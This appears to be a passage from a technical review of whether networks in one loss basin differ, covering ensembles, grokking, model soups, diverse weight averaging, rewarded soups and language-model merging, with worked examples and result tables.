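An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and beats its members only if they make different mistakes, so researchers who build ensembles care whether networks in one basin differ. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found that networks from different random starts reached entirely different modes. Networks sampled along one training run, or from the region around it, made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*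 (2026) also reports high similarity for methods that stay within one basin.

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) argue in *How Good is a Single Basin?* that this result doesn't apply to every set of networks in a basin. The sampling methods in the earlier study started from a fully trained network. The 2024 ensembles split into copies as early in training as they could while staying connected, so the copies had much more training in which to diverge.

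They compared ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 in percentage points. The second column is the difference in accuracy between a network with a random weighted average of the five members' weights and the members themselves, so a value near zero means all five share a basin. The last column is how much more accurate the ensemble is than its average member, which roughly measures how usefully the members differ.

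| Ensemble | Effect of averaging weights | Average member | Ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starts | −68.2 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 |
| Split after a shared phase | +0.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| Split, then distilled | +0.4 | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 |
| Separate starts, distilled | −69.0 | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 |

Ensembling networks that split after a shared phase improved accuracy about half as much as ensembling separately trained ones. Networks in one basin therefore make different mistakes, though their mistakes differ less often than those of separately trained networks. Splitting the copies later made them better connected and their predictions more alike. On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of ensemble differed little in accuracy (94.2% against 94.4%), which fits the weak relationship that Frankle and colleagues saw on the same dataset.

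Lion and colleagues also tried to bring separately trained networks into one basin by reordering their units. Even after all five networks were aligned to one another, random averages of them were 41 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than the individual networks. At least for this network, sharing roughly the first 40 epochs of training produced a common basin, but reordering units did not.

Lion and colleagues' more ambitious method was distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's output probabilities as well as the labels. They took the first network at its splitting point and trained a new copy from there to imitate a second network from another basin, then repeated this for the others. This produced five connected networks whose ensemble came within a point of the ensemble of separately trained networks. They conclude that a single basin contains networks about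 as diverse as those found across basins, although these may be hard to find without help from networks in other basins. They acknowledge that the evidence is less clear for vision transformers.

The last column of the table casts doubt on the claim about diversity. Distillation raised the average member by 1.8 points, but the gain from combining the members fell slightly, to 2.2. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the members improved by 2.9 points and the gain went from 4.0 to 3.9. The ensembles seem to have improved because their members did. Lion and colleagues reject this explanation because distillation barely helped an ensemble of separately trained networks, which went from 78.2 to 78.4. But its members also improved by 1.8 points, while the gain from combining them shrank from 4.7 to 3.2. The experiment does establish that a basin contains better networks than ordinary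 training finds there.

### Different mistakes with the same method

Networks that share a mechanism can still make different predictions. Suppose five classifiers all recognize animals by their outline, which is clear in 80% of the photographs and blurred in the other 20%. Every network classifies the clear photographs correctly. On the blurred ones, small random differences in training affect each network's answer, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others.

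Each network is then 94% accurate. For any two of them, exactly one is right on 8.4% of the photographs, and all five are right on only 83.4%. A majority vote of the five is 96.7% accurate, 2.7 points better than a single network. The networks show this disagreement, low shared count and ensemble gain even though they use the same attribute of the image in the same way.

This objection is strong against any argument that infers different invariances from disagreement. It does less to defend the claim that connected networks make the same predictions, which the counts directly contradict. The objection also fits Yunis and colleagues' description of the hulls. They report that predictions on many training examples can easily flip without raising the loss, as they would for examples close to the decision boundary.

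The objection is incomplete without further evidence, because networks with different mechanisms would also disagree. The networks' confidence would help separate the two cases. If two networks disagree mainly on images where both have low confidence, accidents near the decision boundary are enough to explain the disagreement. They are probably responding to different things if both make different predictions with high confidence. A more direct test would randomize the cue in each image and measure whether all the endpoints of a hull lose the same amount of accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary training images can't replace either test.

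### Do basins correspond to algorithms?

The claim that a low barrier is sufficient is a precise version of a common picture, in which the loss landscape has one basin for each algorithm that solves the task and training leads the network into one of them. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues against this picture using an effect called grokking.

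In grokking, a small network quickly fits its training examples but fails on new ones, then suddenly succeeds on new ones as well after much more training. The standard case is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by a third. In the usual account, the network first memorizes the examples, then its weights drift through the low-loss region of the memorization basin until they reach a path to the general algorithm.

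The post cites an analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the network's internal steps and found instead that the parts that carry out the general algorithm begin to form almost at the start of training, while memorization still determines nearly all of the output. Both develop together for a long time. Performance on new examples improves suddenly when the general algorithm is already nearly accurate and the output comes to depend mainly on it. During most of training, the slope of the loss therefore reflects the algorithm that currently matters most, while another develops without showing in the loss.

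A simplified network makes the connection to barriers clear. Let its output be

(1 − a)·(memorized answer) + a·(calculated answer)

where a is a weight. On the training examples both answers are right, so the loss is zero for every a. A straight line with no barrier runs from the network that only memorizes (a = 0) to the one that only calculates (a = 1), and the two behave differently on every new sum that the first hasn't memorized. This is the two-weight model of outline and ground in another form. Real networks need not keep the two algorithms so neatly apart, and the post's argument rests on how one network develops, not on a barrier measured between an early and a late version of it.

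According to the post, the example may not generalize far, because the modular addition network has far more weights than its task requires. The post also includes a thought experiment in which two independent basins are added together. In a space with many dimensions, training can descend into both at once, although someone looking at the loss would mostly notice the wider one.

One commenter objected that studies by Lubana's and Juneja's teams show the opposite in more realistic settings: two networks lie in the same basin, up to permutation, if and only if they generalize in similar ways. Another replied that this holds at most for straight lines, because Lubana's team easily found curved low-loss paths between networks with different mechanisms. The reply is correct, and "if and only if" is too strong even for straight lines. Lubana's team conjectures only one direction, and the groups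 that Juneja's team found differ on average but vary considerably within each group.

The commenters also disputed the theoretical argument of Lubana and colleagues that curved low-loss paths join all wide enough zero-loss networks. One objected that the proof assumes a network of the minimum size has only one solution up to permutation, which leaves no different mechanisms to connect. The same commenter later decided that another theorem, by Nguyen, does support the conclusion, but only if some layer has two hidden units per training example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so that layer would need 100,000 units. The guarantee may therefore not apply to ordinary networks, but the curved paths that researchers have found in experiments don't depend on it.

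The most substantial reply defended the link between basins and algorithms with a stricter definition of a basin. Under this definition, two points belong to the same basin only if an internal symmetry turns one into the other, so they share intermediate representations as well as answers. The modular addition network therefore moves to another basin each time it gains or loses a small piece of circuitry, and it passes through dozens before it settles. A network that both memorizes and calculates is in a different basin from one that does only one of these.

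Each basin corresponds to one algorithm only because that definition requires it. The same commenter describes the region of zero loss as a mostly connected canyon made up of many such basins. If so, a network can cross from one basin to the next while its training loss stays at zero, and interpolating between networks in the two basins would show no barrier on the training data.

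## Model soups and behaviour on shifted data

A model soup is a single network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks. The average performs poorly if high barriers separate these networks, and it improves on them only if their outputs differ. Soups are therefore useful for finding networks that have low barriers between them but use different mechanisms, especially because researchers usually also test soups on shifted data.

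Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned one pretrained network many times, varying settings such as the learning rate and the random distortions applied to training images. A uniform soup averages all the networks. To make a greedy soup, they ranked the networks by accuracy on held-out images, started with the best, and went down the list, keeping each network only if adding it to the average didn't lower held-out accuracy. On those images, a greedy soup can't do worse than the best single network.

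### Why averaging weights resembles averaging outputs

An ensemble runs all its members and averages their outputs, while a soup runs only once. The two give nearly the same answer when the members' weights are close together. Let θ̄ be the average of the members' weights θ₁, …, θ_M. The output of member m is then

f(x, θₘ) = f(x, θ̄) + ∇f(x, θ̄)·(θₘ − θ̄) + terms of order Δ²

where ∇f holds the rates at which the output changes with each weight, and Δ is the largest distance between a member and the average. The differences θₘ − θ̄ add up to zero, so averaging over the members removes the middle term:

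ensemble's output = soup's output + terms of order Δ²

For squared error, the gain of an ensemble has an exact formula:

ensemble's loss = members' average loss − average squared distance of the members' outputs from their mean

Suppose the right answer is 1 and two networks output 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared-error losses are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Their ensemble outputs the average, 0.9, and has a loss of 0.01. The difference of 0.09 is the squared distance of each output from 0.9. If the two outputs were equal, averaging them would not reduce the loss.

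If a soup of nearby networks has a lower loss than its members have on average, the members probably compute different functions. Parameter symmetries can cause exceptions through the terms of order Δ². For example, the midpoint between the one-unit ReLU network and its copy rescaled by r = 2 outputs 1.125 times as much as either endpoint. If the task is to return x and both endpoints return 8x/9, the midpoint returns x. The loss falls from about 0.012 to 0, although the endpoints compute the same function. Evaluating the ensemble as well exposes such cases, because averaging the endpoints' identical outputs would leave the loss unchanged.

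The approximation gets worse as the members move apart, just as the midpoint's error grew with r for the rescaled copies. For two fine-tuned classifiers, Wortsman's team derived an estimate of the difference in loss:

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α)·[β²·V − C]

Here C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the endpoints, and β is a factor that calibrates the soup's confidence. V measures how much the difference between the endpoints' scores varies across the classes to which the soup gives high probability, averaged over inputs. A bowl-shaped loss has positive C, which favors the soup. The V term always favors the ensemble, but it is small if the endpoints give similar scores or the soup is confident. In a model that is linear in its weights, the two terms cancel because the soup and the ensemble are the same model.

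The estimate assumes that the scores are roughly linear in α. It correlated strongly with the measured differences once the team excluded the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, which carries networks far from their starting weights. The team also points out that a bowl-shaped error curve doesn't guarantee a gain over both endpoints, since its lowest point may be an endpoint.

The approximation fails for networks trained separately. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of separately pretrained language models performed close to chance on downstream benchmarks, although soups slightly outperformed ensembles in continued pretraining. Even where soups work, the first-order argument doesn't explain why they work so well at the distances that fine-tuning moves the weights, and *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) describes the reason as unclear.

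### Accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images

Wortsman's team fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, which include sketches, sculptures and photographs that an older classifier got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "best" means most accurate on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted data (average of five) |
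|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best network | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The soups gain much more on shifted data than on ImageNet. The greedy soup, which kept five networks, is 0.7 points better than the best single network on ImageNet and 2.9 points better on shifted data. The uniform soup is slightly worse than the best single network on ImageNet and 3.6 points better on shifted data. The two best single networks differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on shifted data, so networks from the same starting weights can perform similarly on the training distribution and generalize differently.

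The gains were smaller for ViT-G, a larger network with less room to improve. A greedy soup of 14 of 58 networks raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.72% to 90.94% and accuracy on shifted data from 84.38% to 85.02%.

The team also measured how much more accurate each pair's soup was than the average of its two networks. This advantage tended to be larger when there was a wider angle between the directions in which the two networks had moved from their shared starting weights. But some pairs had an error barrier between them, mainly when the learning rate was high. The greedy recipe usually leaves out networks trained at these rates because they are also less accurate, so it partly selects for networks without barriers between them.

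### Diverse weight averaging

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, divide the expected error of a soup into four parts. The formula is for squared error and for M members that come from the same random training recipe:

expected error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance + terms of order Δ²

The bias is the difference between the right answer and the average output over all possible runs of the recipe. The variance is how much the output changes from run to run, and the covariance is how much two runs deviate from the average in the same direction. The last part, which the paper calls locality, is the error from treating a soup as an ensemble.

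Suppose the variance is 0.10 and the covariance is 0.04. Variance adds 0.10 to a single network's error, whereas variance and covariance together add 0.005 + 0.038 = 0.043 to the error of a soup of 20. If the members were identical, the covariance would also be 0.10 and averaging would not reduce this error. Members should therefore differ in their outputs, but they should also stay close in their weights, and these two aims conflict. As a compromise, Ramé et al. require the members to be linearly connected.

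The formula also predicts which kinds of shift a soup can handle. If the new data contain unfamiliar inputs, such as drawings instead of photographs, training constrains the networks less and the variance grows, but averaging reduces it. If the relation between cue and label changes, the bias grows, and averaging has no effect on bias. As predicted, weight averaging failed on colored handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label in training, with the correlation reversed in the test.

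The team tested soups on shifted data using DomainBed, a benchmark of five datasets that each contain several domains, such as clip art and photographs. They held out one domain at a time for testing, trained on the others, and used images from the training domains to choose networks. The accuracies below are therefore all for shifted data, averaged over the five datasets. The networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, with the last layer fitted before the rest.

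| Method | Accuracy on held-out domains (%) |
|---|---|
| One network | 65.6 |
| Average of weights along one run | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.2 |
| Soup of 20 runs | 67.6 |
| Soup of 60 runs | 68.0 |

The soup of 20 runs did slightly better than an ensemble of 20 runs, so on these data the approximation held well.

The team measured the diversity of two networks as the number of errors only one of them makes divided by the number both make. If each network misclassifies 10% of the images and they share 4%, the ratio is 12/4 = 3. Networks from separate runs had higher ratios than networks saved at different points in a single run. The gain from averaging grew with the ratio, and grew faster in larger soups, as expected from the covariance term. But when the networks had been trained with extreme settings or had differently initialized last layers, a soup could do worse than its members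 despite their diversity.

### Between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version

The members of an ordinary soup are all fine-tuned on the same data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged two networks that had learned from different data. One was CLIP without fine-tuning, which can classify an image by picking the best-matching caption, such as "a photo of a lemon" (zero-shot classification). The other was the same network after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent for a large version of CLIP. ImageNet-A, one of the five shifted datasets, contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

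| Weights | ImageNet | Shifted data (average of five) | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Midpoint | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by nearly ten points and lowered it on shifted data by nearly five. The midpoint was better than both endpoints on all three measures. On ImageNet and each of the five shifted datasets, the accuracy at every α was at least the weighted average of the endpoint accuracies at that α. The two networks therefore had no accuracy barrier on any of the six datasets, even though their accuracy on ImageNet-A differed by 12 points.

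To find out why the blend worked, the team studied the simpler case where only the last layer changes, which makes the soup exactly an ensemble. They measured prediction diversity, the share of images on which the two networks disagree and one of them is right. The zero-shot and fine-tuned networks were diverse on ImageNet and on shifted data, whereas two last layers fitted to the same data had negligible diversity. When the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks disagreed on ImageNet, the blend's prediction matched the fine-tuned network's more often, but on four of the five shifted datasets it matched the zero-shot network's more often. Each network also tended to be more confident than the other on the kind of data where it was more accurate, so a plain average of their scores can favor the better network.

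Averaging can even correct mistakes that both endpoints make. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that the same kind of blend was right on a substantial number of images that both endpoints got wrong. Suppose a brown cow stands on sand. The zero-shot network gives "cow" 0.6 and "camel" 0.8 because of the sand, and the fine-tuned network gives "cow" 0.6 and "horse" 0.8 because of the fur. If each gives the remaining class 0, the averages are 0.6 for "cow" and 0.4 for each of the others. The two networks' mistakes cancel because they point to different classes. (With only two classes, averaging scores can't correct a shared mistake.)

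The paper attributes the corrections to this mechanism and supports it with heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction. The zero-shot and fine-tuned networks relied on different features, and the blend used a wider range of them. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that connected networks can work differently, although heat maps show which regions a network uses, not what it computes from them.

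### Networks trained for different goals

In all these cases, the averaged networks had been trained to give the same correct answers. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead averaged networks they had trained to behave differently. They started from a LLaMA-7b language model fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores each text and training raises the score. For news summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy.

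The paper adapts linear connectivity to this setting. Two networks count as connected if, for each reward R and each α,

R(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≥ αR(θ₁) + (1 − α)R(θ₂)

This is the condition for a zero barrier with the direction reversed, because a reward should be high where a loss should be low. It must hold for both rewards, including the one that a given endpoint did not train on. In the team's experiments, the soups' rewards lay above the straight line between the endpoints' rewards, so varying α gave a range of compromises between completeness and accuracy. These were about as good as the results of training a new network for each weighting of the two rewards, which takes more compute. On a measure where lower is better, the soups scored 0.367 on news and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for the separately trained networks.

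The pattern also held beyond text. Averaging a simulated humanoid trained only for speed with one trained to limit its exertion gave blends that balanced the two goals. Training an object detector on small objects made it worse at detecting large ones, and averaging it with a large-object specialist again gave a compromise. In image generation, a blend that gave one specialist a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 scored better on the other specialist's reward than the other specialist did alone.

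These pairs show that connected networks can behave differently, even on ordinary inputs. They are weaker evidence that the networks' mechanisms differ, because a model rewarded for completeness may write longer summaries while using the same internal steps to read the article. The object specialists come closer to showing a difference in invariances, because their accuracy depends differently on the object's size.

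Rewarded soups also fall outside the original conjectures, which concern two minimizers of the same loss. Each endpoint of a rewarded soup is good on its own reward and may be poor on the other. They still connect because of the local geometry. If each reward is a concave function of the weights near the shared starting point, the inequality above holds for any two endpoints in that region, much as convexity removes the barrier between linear models. Rame's team proves an approximate version for quadratic rewards under further conditions, which they consider reasonable when the weights stay close.

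### Merged language models in 2025 and 2026

Later work on language models confirms that interpolating between networks with deliberately different behavior can produce useful models. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), networks from early in fine-tuning gave more varied answers to mathematics problems, while later ones were right more often on the first try. Interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights kept both advantages. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between an "Instruct" and a "Thinking" version of a language model, and uses linear mode connectivity to argue that the interpolated models are well behaved.

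*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) directly measures the barrier between language models fine-tuned as experts with low-rank adapters. The barrier grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration, and merging still worked for these heavily overfitted experts. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy per token, a rise of 0.35 means the blend gives the right token a probability about 1.4 times lower on average. A barrier of that size is not close to zero, so a useful merge doesn't require strict linear connectivity. The paper concludes that the experts stay in the pretrained model's basin, so merging is limited by how well the method suppresses noise specific to each expert.

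Behavior after a merge can also depend on things that no general measure of interference captures. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged versions of the language model Qwen2.5 and found severe drops in performance on some tasks, such as recognizing paraphrases, under every merging method. In statistical tests, the task explained far more of the drop than the method did. The paper describes intrinsic barriers between tasks, but its evidence for them is performance after merging, not loss along a line between models.

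*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) tests whether a merged model behaves more like an expert when its outputs contain less interference, defined as departure from the sum of the merged parts' separate effects. An intervention removed about 19% of the interference, but prompts with stronger interference did not benefit more from the intervention. The slope between interference and benefit was slightly negative for all three random seeds (−0.074, −0.034 and −0.037), with 240 paired measurements per seed. Although the test covers one setting, the result is a reason not to infer behavior from how smoothly two models combine.

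The size of a barrier also depends on the reference point. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some blends had a lower loss than their endpoints, but the loss rose between those blends, and accuracy dropped where it rose. To detect such rises, the paper measures the barrier from the low points on the line, much as the convexity gap of Juneja and colleagues does.

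### Noise or different strategies

Averaging models into a soup can help because they use different strategies, or because they use the same strategy and their random errors cancel. The formula from diverse weight averaging doesn't distinguish these cases. For example, the correct output for a photograph of a cow on sand might be 1. Under one training recipe, half of the runs learn to use the outline and output 1, and the other half learn to use the ground and output −1. Under another recipe, every run gives equal weight to the outline and the ground, which cancel, and adds a random error of 1 or −1. For this photograph, both recipes have an average output of 0, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0 between independent runs, so the predicted gain from averaging is the same.

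The recipes do differ when we follow each network across many photographs of cows on sand. Under the first recipe, each network is right on all of them or wrong on all of them, while under the second, every network is right on about half. The tests for networks in one basin (randomizing the cue and checking confidence where members disagree) would also work here, and the table adds two more.

| Measurement | If members differ only by noise | If members use different strategies |
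|---|---|---|
| Errors after retraining with a new seed | Fall on different images | Fall mostly on the same images |
| Gain from mixing recipes, compared with the same number of runs of one recipe | About equal | Larger |

Ramé's team ran an experiment close to the last of these comparisons, using photographs, clip art and paintings of household objects and measuring accuracy on the "Art" domain. One ordinarily trained network reached 62.9%, and a soup of such networks reached 67.3%. Soups from two other training objectives reached 67.8% and 67.7%, and a soup mixing all three objectives reached 68.4%. Most of the gain therefore comes from averaging networks trained with a single objective. Mixing objectives adds about half a point to the best single-objective soup, which is no more than the typical spread between data splits. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reducing variance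 within a training recipe, though networks trained with one objective may still differ in strategy.

The evidence for different strategies is stronger for the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks. Refitting the last layer to the same data produced almost no diversity, so training noise can't explain the disagreement between the two. Which network prevails also varies systematically with the data.

The 72 fine-tuned CLIP networks are an intermediate case. The best two differ by four points in accuracy on shifted data. Chance would account for only about half a point on 10,000 images if errors on individual images were independent, so the networks do generalize differently. But one may simply have lost more of CLIP's original robustness than the other, in which case they would differ in how strongly they rely on certain features, not in which features they rely on. The 2021 study found the same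 sensitivity in a smaller CLIP model, where changing the learning rate from 3·10⁻⁵ to 3·10⁻⁶ changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points and accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8.

### The argument that soups show similar generalization

A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, draws the opposite conclusion from soups. It argues that a soup works only if its members are linearly connected, and that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms. It therefore takes successful soups as a sign that the fine-tuned models generalize alike and that fine-tuning is path-independent, meaning that it reaches roughly the same outcome whatever the random seed and data order.

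The post observes that soups work well with models pretrained almost to convergence, such as RoBERTa and T5, while copies of BERT, whose pretraining stopped earlier, often have barriers between them. It suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, which every fine-tuning run then uses. The largest language models at the time had seen their training data only about once, so the post predicts that they would be more like BERT, and that separate fine-tuning runs would produce models with different mechanisms.

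The inference from connectivity to a shared mechanism is weak. The post cites *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* to support it, but Lubana and colleagues conjecture only that networks that share a mechanism are connected. The inference can fail for rewarded soups, whose endpoints are connected but trained for different goals. The comparison of BERT and RoBERTa is also less clear than the post suggests, because Juneja's team found convexity gaps of similar size in both.

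The post acknowledges that a soup improves on its members only if the average has a lower loss than they do, not just an equal one. By the first-order argument, that improvement comes from differences between the members' outputs, so if fine-tuning always reached exactly the same function, averaging would not change the loss. The improvements in text classification are small. Over four tasks, the greedy soups of Wortsman's team beat the best single network by an average of 0.3 points for BERT and about 0.5 for T5. This ordering fits the post's account, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence for it.

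The soup results don't refute path independence either. The post's definition covers only differences in seed and data order, but the soup members also differed in learning rate and other settings. Approximate path independence also requires only that networks generalize alike on average, so they can still differ by noise. Testing the prediction would require fine-tuning starting models with different amounts of pretraining many times each, changing only the seed and data order, and comparing how widely accuracy varies across runs on data where the cue no longer matches the label.
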